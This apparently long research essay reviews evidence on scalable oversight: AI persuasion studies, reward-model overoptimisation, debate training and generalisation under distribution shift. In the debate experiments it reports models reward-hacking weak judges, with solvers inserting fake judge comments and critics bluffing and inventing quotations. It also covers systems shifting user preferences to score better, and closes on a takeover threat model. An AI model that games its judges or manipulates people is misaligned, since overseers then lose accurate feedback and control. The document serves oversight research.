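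Deciding which questions the limit applies to is difficult. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer almost every argument into that 1%. Researchers can see which questions the debaters ask, but would still need to know how often people get them wrong. When one reader asked how anyone could measure that without the right answers, the reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could check some of the answers. Otherwise, it suggested, researchers could raise ε until the debates stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The second method finds the most caution that users will accept, which may be less than safety requires.

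### How persuasive current models are

AI may now have the detailed models of human psychology that Yudkowsky could assume it lacked in 2021. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with elite debaters and other human persuaders, who had large cash incentives and time to prepare. In its first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy before and after a text conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the AI's advantage over elite debaters and professional canvassers at about five points, across nearly 20,000 conversations. Much of that advantage may come from writing faster and at greater length, since coached experts did as well as an AI limited to human speed and message length.

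*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all four models tested changed views on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. The comparison was uneven because the video lasted at most a minute, while the chatbot wrote 614 words in a typical conversation and could answer objections.

A change of opinion about a policy is not necessarily a mistake. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Overseers need to hear reasons, so it helps if an honest system explains them well. A quiz with known answers is therefore a better test for oversight than a change of opinion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an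 old model, and paid people tried to steer participants towards right or wrong answers. The model succeeded more often than the people in both directions.

Part of the effect comes from how people treat an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more likely to be persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. Because this habit is so widespread, a larger jury would not remove the shared bias.

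In a debate, the judge hears each side's opponent argue back, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that persuasive presentation moved the verdicts of 369 judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

Simple warnings do little to help judges resist persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 study of shopping with chatbots, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored product after a chatbot had promoted it. The figure was still 55.5% among people who were told beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products and who saw those products labelled. Training with practice and feedback might do better, but it would need examples of the errors that judges fall for, and a more capable system may find errors that nobody has collected.

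These results do not show that models reason about their listeners in detail. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, a 2026 study of OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders, takes the opposite view in its title. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person knows and wants. A model could beat a human persuader without much of it by quickly supplying many relevant facts. A more direct test would be to have a model predict which wrong answers a particular judge will accept, then compare those predictions with the judge's decisions. Persuasion studies don't make this comparison, so they can't settle whether models have passed Yudkowsky's threshold.

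Tadepalli also finds no evidence that AI persuasion is having comparable effects outside studies. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reaches a similar view and stresses that persuasive ability is hard to measure. These findings are more reassuring about elections than about oversight, because a voter can ignore a chatbot, while a judge is paid to read what the system writes and respond to it, much like a participant in one of these studies.

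The system in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment was probably too weak to model its judges in detail. Researchers who use a leading model today would have to test whether the same is true of theirs. RLHF also supplies a rough substitute for modelling the judges, since the reward model predicts which answers people will approve.

### A system that is poor at modelling people

Yudkowsky suggested a system that is strong at engineering but poor at modelling people. If anyone could build it, it would avoid the human simulator. Some narrow systems come close. AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold without having to predict what a biologist will believe. But it does only one kind of task and cannot discuss what its users want.

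Building a general assistant this way looks much harder. Today's assistants begin by learning to predict human text, which requires some grasp of what people think and want, and they need the same grasp to understand requests. In their thought experiment, Christiano and colleagues take a model to understand the words in a question if it can predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical question that uses them. Such a model already has most of what a human simulator needs. Many of the methods that sandwiching is meant to test also depend on the system's explanations, and a system that could not tell what a novice already knew would explain tax law badly.

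A more limited version would restrict only the reporter, the part of the system that answers questions. One proposal, written for a contest on the diamond problem, would train the reporter so that its internal state is "blind" to minds. The proposal's author had not fully checked whether the known counterexamples defeat it.

Developers could also keep all human text out of a system's training and judge its designs by physical tests. This may be practical for a bridge or a protein, but it would not work for fuzzy tasks such as health advice, where the system also has to write something that people can understand.

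## How hard answers are optimised against the judge

A system can find answers that fool its judges without understanding the judges, by trying many answers and keeping those that score well. Yudkowsky's second condition, that training applied little optimisation power, is about this kind of search.

### Measuring optimisation power

Optimisation power is how strongly a process selects answers for a high score. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring it in bits, based on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The number of bits is how many times you would have to halve the full set to get down to that share. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits. One reader objected that this measures only the result and ignores how many attempts it took. Yudkowsky also accepted that nobody could calculate it exactly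 for most real problems.

Language models make measurement easier because they assign a probability to every answer. Researchers can therefore calculate how far a model has moved from its starting point. They usually use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q(x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer x and P(x) is the probability after optimisation. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A model that now gives only the best tenth of its former answers, in the same proportions as before, has moved ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

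The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a judge or reward model picks the one with the highest score. To find how far this moves the model, rank all its possible answers from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, while the best of n falls at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

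KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, or less if some answers tie. Khan and colleagues' debaters submitted the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument, so each argument received at most 1.8 nats of optimisation. Most of the experiments in which people oversaw a model did not train it against those people's judgements.

### Why search finds the judge's errors

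Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, at random. A single bad answer will almost never get through. In 1,000 independent tries, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and in 5,000 tries it is over 99%.

The harm this does depends on how often the system also finds good answers. If one try in ten is right and the judge accepts every right answer, about 99% of the accepted answers are right. If only one try in 10,000 is right, 91% of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the judge is just as accurate. A single try at the harder question would almost certainly produce no accepted answer, but 5,000 tries almost always produce one, and it is usually wrong. This matters for oversight because people most want help with the questions on which good answers are rare.

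Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because its attempts are not independent. Once the judge has accepted a bad answer, training makes similar answers more likely, so a rare mistake can become the model's usual behaviour. The judge's error rate on answers from the untrained model is then a poor guide to its error rate on answers from the trained one.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of answers changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on most of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled, then optimised GPT-3 models against those smaller reward models.

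The smaller model's score, the proxy reward, kept rising. The true reward rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

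The true reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n this means α − 2βd = 0, and for reinforcement learning α − β − β ln d = 0.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | About 2.7 times the peak distance |

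With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats and about 200 billion samples, so the compute required is enough to keep most users of best-of-n from going that far. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

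Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results well for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is good evidence that people can extrapolate from weaker to stronger optimisation, at least when the judge, the model and the kind of question stay the same and the true reward can be measured. A model with six billion parameters also reached its peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The more capable model therefore did not overoptimise sooner, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

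They also warned against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform its behaviour and add little divergence. An author who wants to report how much optimisation an experiment applied, as Yudkowsky asked, therefore has to name the method and give the rise in proxy reward as well as the divergence in nats.

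The problem also occurs in some newer algorithms that have no separate reward model and train the answering model directly on people's comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these algorithms. They used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality.

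### Stopping at the right time

Developers can't tell from the proxy reward when to stop training, because it rises both before and after the peak. They know d, but to locate the peak they also need α and β, which they can't estimate without true scores.

Developers could estimate α and β on tasks that experts can check and assume that the values hold elsewhere. For reinforcement learning, the position of the peak depends only on the ratio α/β. If the true ratio is 2, developers who estimate it at 1.5 stop too early and miss 9% of the possible gain. Those who estimate it at 2.5 stop too late and miss 18%, and those who estimate it at 3 miss all of it. Small errors are therefore fairly harmless, and it is better to stop early than late. But developers can't tell how large their error is on a task that nobody can check.

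Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to the training reward, but this did not solve the problem in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping training sooner, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

Collecting fresh ratings as the model changes should help more. If developers retrain the reward model at k equal intervals over the same distance, and α and β stay the same, the formula predicts an extra true reward of βd ln k. Retraining corrects the reward model's mistakes in predicting its judges' ratings, but not the judges' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues' experiments contain only the first kind of mistake, since the large reward model was right by definition. The researchers mention an earlier project in which people rated a robotic hand and it learned only to appear to grasp a ball, a trick that more ratings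 from the same people would also have rewarded.

Even with judges who make no systematic errors, ratings are a slow way to buy room for optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the true gain in a simple model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

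K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. When ratings are plentiful, only K limits the improvement. Best-of-16 can then improve the average answer by at most 1.9 standard deviations, even with a perfect judge. When K is large, the ratings limit the improvement, and further optimisation can't make the answers any better.

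The theory suggests setting K at about ln(pM), which is about 7 nats for a thousand relevant comparisons and 14 for a million. This thousandfold increase in data doubles the safe amount of optimisation and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward grew at about this rate, even when the researchers added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, so they did not test errors that human judges share.

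### When rare errors are enormous

The simplest kind of error is random noise added to the true score. If quality and noise both follow bell curves and are independent, the share of any rise in proxy reward that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of the rise in the proxy score is real. True quality grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it did fall, so such noise cannot fully explain their results. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

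The harm from independent errors depends on how common very large ones are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper compares light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

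In a hypothetical heavy-tailed case, the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³, so one answer in a trillion scores above 10,000. If a model starts giving such an answer once in every thousand replies and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least about 10. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, roughly a hundredth of that for best-of-16, because the model's behaviour has hardly changed. Giving answers that score above a million once in 100,000 replies raises the average by as much, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of scoring above t were e^−t instead, raising the average by 10 in this way would require about 10 nats.

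Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, some models can reach any proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL divergence, with no gain in true quality. A limit on KL divergence therefore gives no protection against such errors. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

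Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. A search for text that would get an extreme score from one of them found only slightly higher scores, in text the language model would almost never write. A model that used the best of these texts in 1% of its replies would move 13 nats and gain about 0.02 points. This is reassuring about those reward models but less so about judges in general, because the favourable result assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably are not.

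Developers can also change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises making very rare answers common much more heavily. In the example above, the penalty for the first tactic is about 14 nats under one version of Rényi divergence, instead of 0.02 under KL. The paper proves that for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed cap on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward from growing without limit.

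Limiting the score itself has the same effect. A judge who only accepts or rejects answers cannot give one of them a score of a million. But a wrongly accepted answer still gets the highest possible score, and an error that affects many questions can do a lot of harm even if no single score is extreme.

### Training against a weaker judge

Even light optimisation can expose a weak judge's flaws. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues had a model write up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming questions and select the one most likely to convince a judge. Choosing the best of 20 amounts to about two nats of optimisation. As the number of solutions rose, the judge accepted more of the selected ones, but fewer were correct. Adding a critic removed the effect. The test was small and involved no training.

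Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the fuller experiment at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the judging). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged and which could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

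In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided eight times whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of those decisions in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. The critic's reward was one minus the reward for the solution. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but not to train either version. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model directly on correct answers.

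| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | As training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | The judge approved more solutions, but fewer were correct |
| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Kenton and colleagues put the PGR of debate at 45%, using the baseline's peak as the lower score. The formula for weak-to-strong experiments uses the weak supervisor's own score instead. With the judge's 66.7% as the lower score, the baseline recovers 56% of the gap at its peak and debate recovers 76%. Training against an unaided weak judge therefore worked quite well for a while, but further training undid the gains, and a developer without the answers could not have known when to stop. For this reason, debate's stability matters more than the two points it adds to the score.

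The researchers also measured how well the judge's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Accuracy would be misleading because a judge who accepted every answer would be right 73% of the time if 73% of the answers were right. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but took much longer to fall under debate.

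In the baseline, the model began adding comments to its solutions that were written as though they came from the judge. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A person reading a few dozen transcripts would probably have noticed the problem without knowing any of the answers, though subtler errors might not be visible this way.

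A further experiment suggests why models learn to exploit a judge so readily. When the researchers used only a fifth of the problems, training on correct answers generalised much less well to new problems, while learning to convince the judge was less affected. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that works on the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil a model's behaviour on many others.

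### What debate needed to work

In early debate trials, the critic's replies grew longer and longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long criticism. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the contest balanced. They think that without such limits, debate training would exploit the judge by default. But a subtle mistake in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limits also remove some of the help that debate is supposed to provide.

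Training also overrode the researchers' instructions, because the reward shaped behaviour more than the prompt did. The researchers told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early on it often did, but its reward depended on the solution losing, and it later almost never conceded. It learned the useful skill of finding skipped steps, but it also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. In another trial, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode that instruction too, this time for the better.

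A weaker judge needed more debate. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the ordinary judge without a reply. But the debaters behaved no better, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations of its own.

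Asking the judge to choose between two solutions, as people do in RLHF, led to faster reward hacking than the baseline, and so did having the model write its solution in short numbered steps. Both changes might have seemed likely to make judging easier.

The result comes from only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with correct answers. The researchers report a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too confident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The judge and the debaters also come from the same family of models and may differ less than people and a superhuman system would. Mathematics also gives a judge something firm to check, and Kenton and colleagues expect that telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones may be much harder on fuzzy tasks.

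Wells, Velja and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Solutions became more accurate with debate than with the judge alone, but less accurate than with training on correct answers. In the longer form of debate, the judge's verdicts got sharply worse after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

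The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates it sometimes began by agreeing that the solution was right, then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge was also misled, though more slowly.

Solutions were able to improve while the judge was failing because the training algorithm compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. If harsh criticism lowers all their scores by a similar amount, the better ones can still score above average. This would stop working if the judge rejected every solution, because the scores would no longer differ.

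| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Problems that the model still had to learn to solve | Problems that the model could mostly solve already |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, several hundred words, per turn |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed accurate for longer than in the baseline | Rejected more correct solutions over time |
| Accuracy of solutions | Rose, then held steady | Rose |

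A likely reason for the difference is that the critic could write at length, since Kenton and colleagues had the same trouble before they set their limits. They point instead to the easier problems in the other experiment. A critic has few real errors to find when most solutions are already right. No one has varied these factors separately, and Wells and colleagues report only one run of each kind.

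*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that on code and logic problems a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its criticism as a claim to check. Researchers can measure this condition before training. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions well when they rewarded it for doing so, but it learned much more slowly to persuade the judge of the truth. A knowledgeable critic may therefore be of limited use to a judge who is hard to convince.

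It is also unclear how much the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that debate with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline, while Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which an untrained critic may do better than a trained one. Training improves both a critic's judgement and its ability to trick the judge, so the answer probably depends on how easy the judge is to trick.

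### When researchers optimise against the experts

Researchers also search, trying one method after another and using the experts' grades to decide which one to keep. Bowman and colleagues called this the outer loop.

If 100 methods are equally good and random noise in the grading spreads their scores along a bell curve, the top score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the winner will look that much better than it is. If every method really gets 75% right and experts grade 200 answers from each, one standard deviation is about three percentage points, so the winner will score about 83%. The inflation is smaller if all the methods answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, because their scores then partly rise and fall together.

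When experts pick the best of several methods, the mathematics is the same as in best-of-n sampling, where a judge picks the best of several answers. Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root law for optimisation partly to earlier work on selection bias in data analysis. The formula for noisy rewards also applies, so if the methods' true quality varies as much as their luck, about half of the winner's lead over the average comes from true quality.

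Testing a method on new questions fixes this part of the problem. Its luck on the old questions doesn't carry over, so its new score is a fair estimate of how good it is on questions of that kind. The estimate stops being fair if the researchers adjust the method and test it on the same new questions again, because they are then using those questions to search for a better method. The automated researchers that Wen and colleagues studied are an extreme case, since they could submit results without limit. Testing on new questions from the same subject also doesn't show whether the method works in other subjects.

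Fresh tasks do not correct errors in the grading. Suppose the tax lawyers who grade the answers are too generous to any that cite a statute, and one of the 100 methods happens to produce many citations. If that adds ten undeserved points to its score, it will probably beat all the lucky methods, and it will keep its advantage on every new set of questions these lawyers grade. New experts can expose the error if they don't share this habit, but if most tax lawyers share it, a second panel will repeat the mistake. Researchers would then need a different kind of check, such as giving the experts more time or comparing their verdicts with what courts later decided.

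Unequal effort can bias a comparison similarly. Wells and colleagues state that they hoped for a positive result and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison procedure, which gave debate more chances to look good. Few authors report such differences in effort. If they stated how many versions of each method they tried, readers could make a rough correction, because the best of 10 equally good versions would score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

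## When the world changes between training and use

Yudkowsky's third condition was that the AI meets the same environment in testing as in training. This condition can fail in three ways, all of which could happen to a model that novices have trained to answer tax questions. People may bring it harder cases than any in its training. Its owners may let it file returns and move clients' money when it previously only gave advice. Its advice may also change the tax system. If millions of people use a loophole it recommends, the legislature may close the loophole, making the advice wrong.

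Yudkowsky asked specifically about changes that an AI "smarter than when it was trained" would cause. These are the hardest to prepare for, because researchers can't sample questions from the changed world before the changes happen. They can already test a model on harder questions and try out some new powers in a simulation.

### Harder tasks

If people can judge only the easier tasks in a subject, they could train a system on those and hope that its skill carries over to the harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. The labels are mostly right, unlike in weak-to-strong training, but the training tasks are easier than the ones that matter.

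In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave open models of up to 70 billion parameters easy examples, hard examples or none, then tested them on hard questions. The questions covered school science, high-school and college science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. Easy examples usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard ones did. Hase and colleagues suggest that the models already had the knowledge, and that examples of any difficulty brought it out. Easy examples can even be the better choice, because people label hard questions more slowly and make more mistakes.

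A model's ability to judge answers may carry over to harder problems better than its ability to write them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained reward models on competition mathematics problems of levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions to problems of levels 4 and 5. A small model that learned from these scores solved 34% of a test covering all five levels, more than it did when trained on solutions or final answers to problems of every level. Newer models score far higher, but the comparison is still encouraging for oversight, which depends more on judging answers than on writing them.

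Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got a much less hopeful result. They used the answers of thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question in six tests was for such models. Their formula has the same form as the one for reward models, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two scores. They sorted each test's questions into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the distance grew, and the trained model sometimes did worse than before training.

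Kordi and colleagues think that earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalisation because those studies used only two or three levels of difficulty and relied on human measures of it, such as school grade. These measures have little to do with how difficult a question is for a model, so a set of questions that people consider easy will include many that are hard for a model.

For oversight, though, human difficulty is the right measure to start from, because people can only use tasks they can judge for training. Helpfully, questions that are easy for people cover a wide range of difficulty for models. But the results of Kordi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over poorly to tasks beyond every expert if those tasks are also harder for the model than anything people can label.

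The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares several methods on problems about graphs (sets of points and the links between them). When models were trained on small problems, every method except plain training on given answers improved their performance on large ones, and reinforcement learning did best. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew, and models handled a change in how a problem was represented less well than an increase in its size.

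### When the labels get worse as well

Overseers may also judge less accurately when a task is unfamiliar. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a different machine. To imitate this, they trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. A stronger model then learned from those labels. On 11 of the 19 kinds, it was less accurate than its weak teacher. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, the stronger models had nearly always beaten their teachers, but those teachers labelled the same kind of data they had learned from.

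Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN, a remedy that uses several teachers. The student begins with the examples on which all the teachers agree, then adjusts the weight it gives to each teacher as training continues. In most cases the student gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although nothing in the training identified that teacher. The method needs at least one teacher that still performs well after the change. If every radiologist misreads the new scans in the same way, the student cannot correct the error by changing how much weight it gives to each of them.

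Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether their filter, the small network that picks out a teacher's correct labels, still worked when the task changed. In one experiment they trained the filter on grade-school arithmetic, then used it to select labels for competition mathematics. They chose a Llama model as the student because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with spurious rewards. Training with unfiltered labels lowered the student's score from 45.8% to 43.0%. Filtered labels raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with correct answers.

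When the filter was trained on one multiple-choice test and used on others, it ranked a correct label above a wrong one about 92% of the time. That fell to 56% when it was trained on chess puzzles and used on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 50%. A developer would therefore need to know in advance whether a new task resembles the old one in the ways that affect the filter's accuracy.

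More capability does not necessarily help. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in how the labels relate to the inputs. In its case study from cell biology, weak labels were useful within one setting, but what a model learned at one time point did not carry over to others. A more powerful model fitted the setting it was trained in better but still failed on the others, where its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. This is only one narrow case, but if the relationship between labels and inputs changes, a more capable model may just learn the old relationship more thoroughly.

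### Predictions that change what they predict

In all of these experiments, the researchers changed the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions change the data. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on new data, but the retrained model changes the world again, so its data can also go out of date.

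Suppose a newspaper forecasts how many thousand people will try to withdraw their savings from a bank. One thousand would come anyway, and each thousand in the forecast frightens another ε thousand into coming. If the newspaper always uses the latest turnout as its next forecast θ, the forecasts follow the rule

θ(next) = 1 + εθ

which Perdomo and colleagues use in one of their proofs. Starting from a forecast of zero, the results are as follows.

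| Round | Forecast with ε = 0.5 | Forecast with ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 187 |

When ε is between 0 and 1, the forecasts settle at 1/(1 − ε), where the forecast and the turnout agree. For ε = 0.5 that value is 2, and each round halves the distance to it. It rises to 10 for ε = 0.9 and 20 for ε = 0.95, so when ε is close to 1, a slightly stronger public reaction leads to a much higher final forecast. With ε = 1.2, each increase is 20% larger than the one before, and the forecasts grow until the bank runs out of customers.

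Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the training penalty rises around its lowest point, and β measures how strongly the penalty's slope responds to changes in the data or the model. In the bank example γ and β are equal, so the limit is 1. The theorem assumes that the penalty has a single, well-defined lowest point. This is not generally true for large neural networks, so the theorem can't offer a guarantee for them, but it does indicate what can go wrong.

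People may also react against a prediction. If drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam, the jam may not happen. After retraining, the app predicts a clear road, the drivers return, and the cycle can repeat forever. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that including data from earlier rounds makes retraining settle in a broader class of problems. In the rule above, this helps at ε = −1.2, where plain retraining swings more widely each time but training on an equal mix of the last two rounds settles at about 0.45. At ε = 1.2, the same mix only slows the growth. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that many algorithms that update as new data arrive also reach a stable point.

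A stable point isn't necessarily a good one. At ε = 0.5 the newspaper's final forecast is perfectly accurate, but it has doubled the run on the bank. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable model is close to the one that predicts most accurately. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where the two are far apart, and even one where retraining leads to the least accurate model.

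In a sandwiching experiment, ε is close to zero because a model's answers about tax law, for example, don't change the law or the answer key. The experiment therefore can't show how strongly the world would respond to a system that millions of people use. For a more capable system, ε will probably be larger because more people will act on what it recommends. Judges who use an assistant every day may also come to share its opinions. Their later ratings would then partly repeat its earlier answers, and retraining on those ratings could reinforce a mistake.

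### When a system gains from the change

The newspaper gains nothing from the panic it causes, but other systems can score better by changing their own inputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news service scored on how well it predicts what its readers will click. The service can improve by learning more about its readers or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict, and the score doesn't show which it did.

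Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of whether a learning algorithm would exploit this. A program has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so it should predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round and can reduce later error by more.

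Ordinary training did not find the trick, because it corrected the program only for its current errors. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop, programs often learned the trick, although the measure of success had not changed. In a simulated news service, the outer loop also made users' interests change sooner, faster and further.

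As a remedy, the researchers kept moving each program between copies of the environment so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

The result matters for oversight because companies also have an outer loop if they try several versions of an assistant and keep the one that users like best. This selection could favour versions that influence people over time, even if nothing in their training rewards it. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. They don't consider every change that a system causes harmful. A collision warning device, for example, is supposed to make its own predictions false by helping drivers avoid crashes.

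### The first critical try

An AI with new powers might be able to take control of the world rather than influence it gradually. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that alignment methods would then have to work the first time.

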